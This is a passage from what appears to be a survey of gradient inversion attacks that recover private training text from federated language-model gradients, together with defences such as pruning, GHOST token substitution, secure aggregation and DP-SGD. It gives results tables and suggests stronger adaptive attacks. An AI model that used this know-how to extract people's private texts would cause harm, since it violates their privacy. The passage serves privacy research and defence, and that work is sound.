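To attack a new defence, the server only has to change step 2. BERT's gradient has about 86 million entries when the embeddings are frozen, so the attack assigns the entries to random bins and sums each bin, which cuts the network's input to 1 per cent of its original size. Training the network took about three hours on one graphics card.

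Wu and colleagues compared this attack with TAG, the gradient-matching attack from 2021. They attacked single texts from a BERT classifier trained on CoLA and a small language model trained on 16-token WikiText passages. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

| Defence | TAG, CoLA | Trained network, CoLA | TAG, WikiText | Trained network, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 65.2 | 71.9 | 86.9 |
| Send only the sign of each entry | 8.8 | 69.9 | 100 | 64.4 |
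| Keep the largest 1 per cent of entries | 43.3 | 60.1 | 48.5 | 64.2 |
| Add noise | 33.9 | 53.1 | 66.2 | 78.8 |

When only the signs of the gradient were sent, TAG recovered little text on CoLA, but the trained attack network did slightly better than it did with the full gradient. On WikiText, TAG recovered everything from the signs, which Wu and colleagues think happened because its objective happened to suit signs in that case. A low score for one attack therefore doesn't show that the text can't be recovered from the gradient.

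The attacker may not need realistic auxiliary data. On WikiText, training the network on random words drawn at their usual frequencies gave scores of 82.6 or more under every defence, higher than training on real passages. Random words worked less well on CoLA. The language tests used only batches of one, and Wu and colleagues expect larger batches to make learning harder.

### Pruning, freezing and larger batches

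Pruning sets most of the gradient's entries to zero. The largest 1 per cent of entries can still reveal much of a short text, as the table shows. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed 99 per cent of entries at random instead of keeping the largest. DAGER scored 100 on GPT-2 with company emails, with or without this pruning.

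That result is surprising, because random zeros should move the gradient's columns out of the space of token vectors and so disrupt DAGER's span check. Perhaps the experiment did not prune the gradients that DAGER uses. The trained network's results are better evidence against pruning.

Freezing the embeddings hides the list of tokens, but Wu and colleagues froze them in all their language tests and still recovered text. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a broader defence that freezes the attention matrices and adds noise to the gradients of the embeddings and of each block's first feed-forward matrix. Its tests on GPT-2 show how an attack can switch to whichever gradient remains:

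| Protection | DAGER's ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Frozen attention | 50.9 |
| Noise on the embedding gradient | 100 |
| Both | 2.7 |

With both protections in place, a version of DAGER that read the feed-forward gradient instead still scored 26.5. A stronger setting replaced that gradient with noise and reduced the score to 2 or 3. The full defence barely changed GPT-2's perplexity, at 25.6 compared with 26.0.

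GRAB, which matches gradients and doesn't use the span check, was harder to stop. Its average score fell from 66.0 to 28.3 on film reviews and from 53.3 to 46.3 on WikiText, but rose from 38.8 to 52.6 on dialogues. Each average covers only a few sentences. *AEGIS* gives DAGER's remaining score as at most 0.5 in the text but 2 to 9 in the main table.

DAGER fails above a certain batch size, but SOMP and the subtraction attack recovered text from larger batches, so a batch size that stops DAGER may not stop other attacks.

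### Training on substitute tokens

GHOST, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, changes the text and leaves the gradient alone. The client replaces every token before training, so an attack that works perfectly recovers the substitutes. These have to look wrong to a reader but nearly right to the model. GHOST chooses them in two stages:

1. For each token in the vocabulary, it lists the 70 tokens with the closest embeddings. It discards likely synonyms, such as tokens that appear in each other's lists, and other forms of the same word, such as "went" for "go".
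2. For each sentence, it tries the remaining substitutes at every position. It keeps those that bring the model's activations closest to the activations for the original sentence, across all layers.

In one example, "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" became "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions". Training can still work because the model processes the two sentences in similar ways. For a classifier, the client also keeps the original label.

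Feng and colleagues tested DLG, TAG, LAMP and GRAB on BERT models, and DAGER on BERT, GPT-2 and three LLaMA models. All five attacks used a batch size of one, the easiest case for an attacker. ROUGE-1 was between 1 and 8 with the GHOST defence, whereas DAGER scored 87 to 100 on the undefended decoders. Ten volunteers compared 50 original sentences with their substitutes and gave them an average rating of 1.43 for similarity of meaning on a scale from 1 to 5.

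The cost varied widely between models:

| Model and data | Measure | Original text | Substitute text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, film reviews | Accuracy | 92% | 82% |
| BERT large, question topics | Accuracy | 66% | 47% |
| DeBERTa large, film reviews | Accuracy | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-2, company emails | Perplexity | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, company emails | Perplexity | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, company emails | Perplexity | 3.5 | 15.3 |

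A drop of ten or more points in accuracy would matter in most applications, though Feng and colleagues call the loss slight. The perplexities are also hard to interpret. LLaMA-2 7B had a perplexity of over seven million on the emails before fine-tuning, which is implausible for ordinary English. The measurement may have counted padding tokens. Substitutes probably suit classification better than teaching a model facts, because a model that never sees "warfarin" can't learn when doctors prescribe it.

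Feng and colleagues tested GHOST against five adaptive attacks, assuming that the attacker had recovered the substitute text perfectly and knew all of GHOST's settings. This is a sensible assumption because the gradient contains nothing about the original text beyond what the substitutes and the label reveal. Four of the attacks looked up the tokens that each substitute could stand for and picked one by similarity. The fifth trained LLaMA-3.2 3B to translate the substitute text back into the original. The highest ROUGE-1 across the five attacks was 29.

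Better attacks seem possible. The four look-up attacks chose each word without considering its neighbours, and none of the five attacks used GHOST's selection rule. An attacker could search for fluent sentences whose activations match those of the substitute text, then run GHOST on each guess to check whether it produces similar substitutes.

Usefulness and leakage also seem to go together. On film reviews, DeBERTa large lost the least accuracy of the nine classifiers, but the translation attack scored 18 on it and 6 to 11 on the others. GHOST has no privacy proof. Its theorem about gradients gives an upper limit on how much the original and substitute gradients differ, but a privacy proof would need a lower limit.

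### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each client's gradient from the server but leaves the total unchanged. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, for each gradient entry. One client adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Suppose A and B share the mask 8, A and C share 3, and B and C share 6:

| Client | Own entry | Masks | Message to server |
|---|---|---|---|
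| A | 5 | +8, +3 | 16 |
| B | 2 | −8, +6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −3, −6 | −5 |
| Total | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Real protocols use very large masks and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so a single message looks like a random number. They also need a way to remove the masks of clients that drop out. The amount of communication the original protocol required grew with the square of the number of clients, though *AEGIS* notes that later versions require much less.

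The server can no longer attack one client's gradient or tell which client contributed a text. But it still receives the total of the clients' gradients, which is the gradient of one large batch. If ten clients each train on eight sentences of 20 tokens, the total covers 1,600 tokens. That is more than GPT-2 base's hidden dimension of 768 but well below LLaMA-2 7B's 4,096, so DAGER could in principle still work on the larger model. If the model has untied, trainable embeddings, the server can also use the total to identify every token that any client used as input.

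An attacker can therefore treat the whole group as one client, as the curious client did. The attacker would not know who sent a text, but that may be little protection when the text contains a name.

Secure aggregation also depends on the other clients not colluding with the server. If the server controls nine of ten clients, it can subtract their gradients from the total and isolate the tenth client's gradient. *AEGIS* lists malicious servers and colluding participants among the threats that secure aggregation does not stop.

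### DP-SGD

DP-SGD limits how far any one text can change the gradient, then adds enough noise to obscure a change of that size. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each text.
2. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random Gaussian noise to every entry, with a standard deviation of σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
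5. Divide by the batch size and use the result to update the model.
6. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the chosen budget.

Suppose C and σ are both 1, and a batch holds two texts whose gradients in a two-weight model are (3, 4) and (−0.3, 0.4). The first gradient has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The other has length 0.5 and stays the same. Their sum is (0.3, 1.2). If the random noise is (−0.9, 0.5), the noisy sum is (−0.6, 1.7), and dividing by two gives (−0.3, 0.85).

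Suppose an observer wants to know whether the first text was in the batch. Without that text, the sum before noise would have been (−0.3, 0.4). Under the Gaussian formula, the noisy sum (−0.6, 1.7) is only 1.4 times as likely with the text as without it, so the observer learns little. Without clipping, the same noise would have produced a noisy sum of (1.8, 4.9), which is about 130,000 times as likely with the text as without it.

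The privacy guarantee limits these ratios. Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less one example can change the probabilities. The number δ allows a small chance that this limit fails, and should be close to zero. The step in the example has an ε of about 4.4 if δ is 10⁻⁵. Privacy loss accumulates over training. The simplest rule adds up the ε and δ values of all the steps, and more careful accounting gives a lower total.

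### What the guarantee says about reconstruction

Suppose a private text contains a random six-digit patient number that appears nowhere else. An attacker who sees nothing has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. The definition limits how far the whole training run can raise that chance, apart from the small extra δ:

| ε for the whole run | Highest chance of recovering the number |
|---|---|
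| 1 | About 3 in a million |
| 8 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 16 | No useful limit |

These limits also hold for adaptive attacks. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the property responsible, called post-processing: computation on the output can't weaken the guarantee if it doesn't use the private data. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker knows the defence, trains its own networks and has unlimited computing power.

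The guarantee covers one example at a time, so a name that appears in fifty documents gets much weaker protection than a name in one. It also doesn't prevent correct guesses based on general knowledge, such as which drug usually treats a condition.

Adding noise without clipping, as the TIGER tests did, gives no such guarantee and makes test results hard to compare. *AEGIS* reports that noise of 0.1 failed to stop DAGER, whereas noise of 0.00001 was enough in the TIGER tests. Without a common limit on gradient length, the noise level alone is a poor measure of how well a text is hidden. *TIGER* lists different clipping strategies among the defences that still need testing. Clipping without noise doesn't work either, since it left the curious client's results unchanged.

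The protection DP-SGD gives also depends on who adds the noise. If each client completes the DP-SGD step before sending its gradient, the guarantee holds against the server. If the server adds the noise, it has already seen the clean gradients, so the guarantee protects only against people who see the resulting model. Chen, Luo and colleagues tested their adapter attack with the server adding noise to the clients' combined gradients. A curious server could attack before adding this noise. The attack on the noisy gradients always succeeded at a noise level of 0.01 and never at 1.5, but the higher level made the model unusable.

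Secure aggregation lets each of 100 clients add noise with a tenth of the required standard deviation. The summed gradient then has the full amount of noise, and the server never sees the individual gradients, which have too little.

### What DP-SGD costs

In recent measurements, DP-SGD made fine-tuned models worse, by an amount that depended on the set-up. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) fine-tuned LoRA adapters on company emails and news text. Average perplexity was 18.8 without DP-SGD and between 26.4 and 29.3 with it, depending on the privacy budget. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found a noticeable loss of quality with LLaMA-2 even at ε = 10. Training with DP-SGD also took 7, 11 and 31 times as long on its three datasets, and *LoRA-Leak* concludes that the method is impractical for real deployment.

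The extra time comes partly from computing a gradient for each text instead of one for the batch. *PrivMedChat* (2026) therefore trains LoRA adapters, which make those gradients smaller and reduce the number of entries that need noise. The LoRA adapters in *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* had about 498,000 trainable weights. If each text's gradient is clipped to length C and the noise multiplier is 1, the noise vector would have a length of about 700C. Eight clipped gradients add up to at most 8C, while a batch of 4,096 could reach 4,096C. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* also tested smaller adapters, with about 66,000 weights, which gave lower perplexity than LoRA at every privacy budget.

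This explains why DP-SGD needs large batches. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) used batches of 4,096, a clipping limit of 1 and adapters of rank 4, for ε values of 8 and 16. Each model took about 24 hours on one A100 GPU, so the computation need not be prohibitive. When Feng and colleagues clipped gradients and added noise with batches of only 32, accuracy on film reviews fell by 3 to 38 percentage points across four BERT models.

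A fairly high ε may still stop today's attacks. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) tested attacks that try to identify which texts were in the training data of LLaMA-3.2 1B, and at ε = 10 they did little better than guessing. However, those attacks targeted the trained model, and an attacker who sees every gradient has much more information.

### Private training in Google's keyboard

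*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google combines federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy to train the language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard. Each phone clips its total update, and the server adds noise to the sum of the updates from a large group of phones. Because clipping limits a phone's whole update, the privacy guarantee covers everything a user contributed, not just one sentence.

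Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reported more than 30 such models in at least seven languages and 15 countries. The strength of their privacy guarantees varied greatly, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Google Research calls ε = 1 strong and ε = 10 reasonable. By the patient-number calculation, ε = 13.69 would allow a recovery chance of up to 88 per cent.

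Differential privacy alone doesn't hide individual updates from Google, because the server adds the noise after combining them. Secure aggregation can hide them, and a newer system runs in secure hardware designed to keep its operator from seeing the data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports a live test of this system on an English model. The privacy loss, measured by zCDP, fell from 0.641 for the old model to 0.215 for the new one. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion gives ε values of about 8.3 and 4.7. Typing speed and the rate at which users changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

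The paper's privacy calculations assume 5,000 rounds with 6,500 participants in each. A few hospitals fine-tuning a model together could not reach that scale, so they would have to accept either more noise relative to the training signal or a weaker privacy guarantee. Gboard's models are also small enough to run on a phone. Google is trying to extend the approach by combining private training with synthetic text. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) says this combination can improve both small and large language models.
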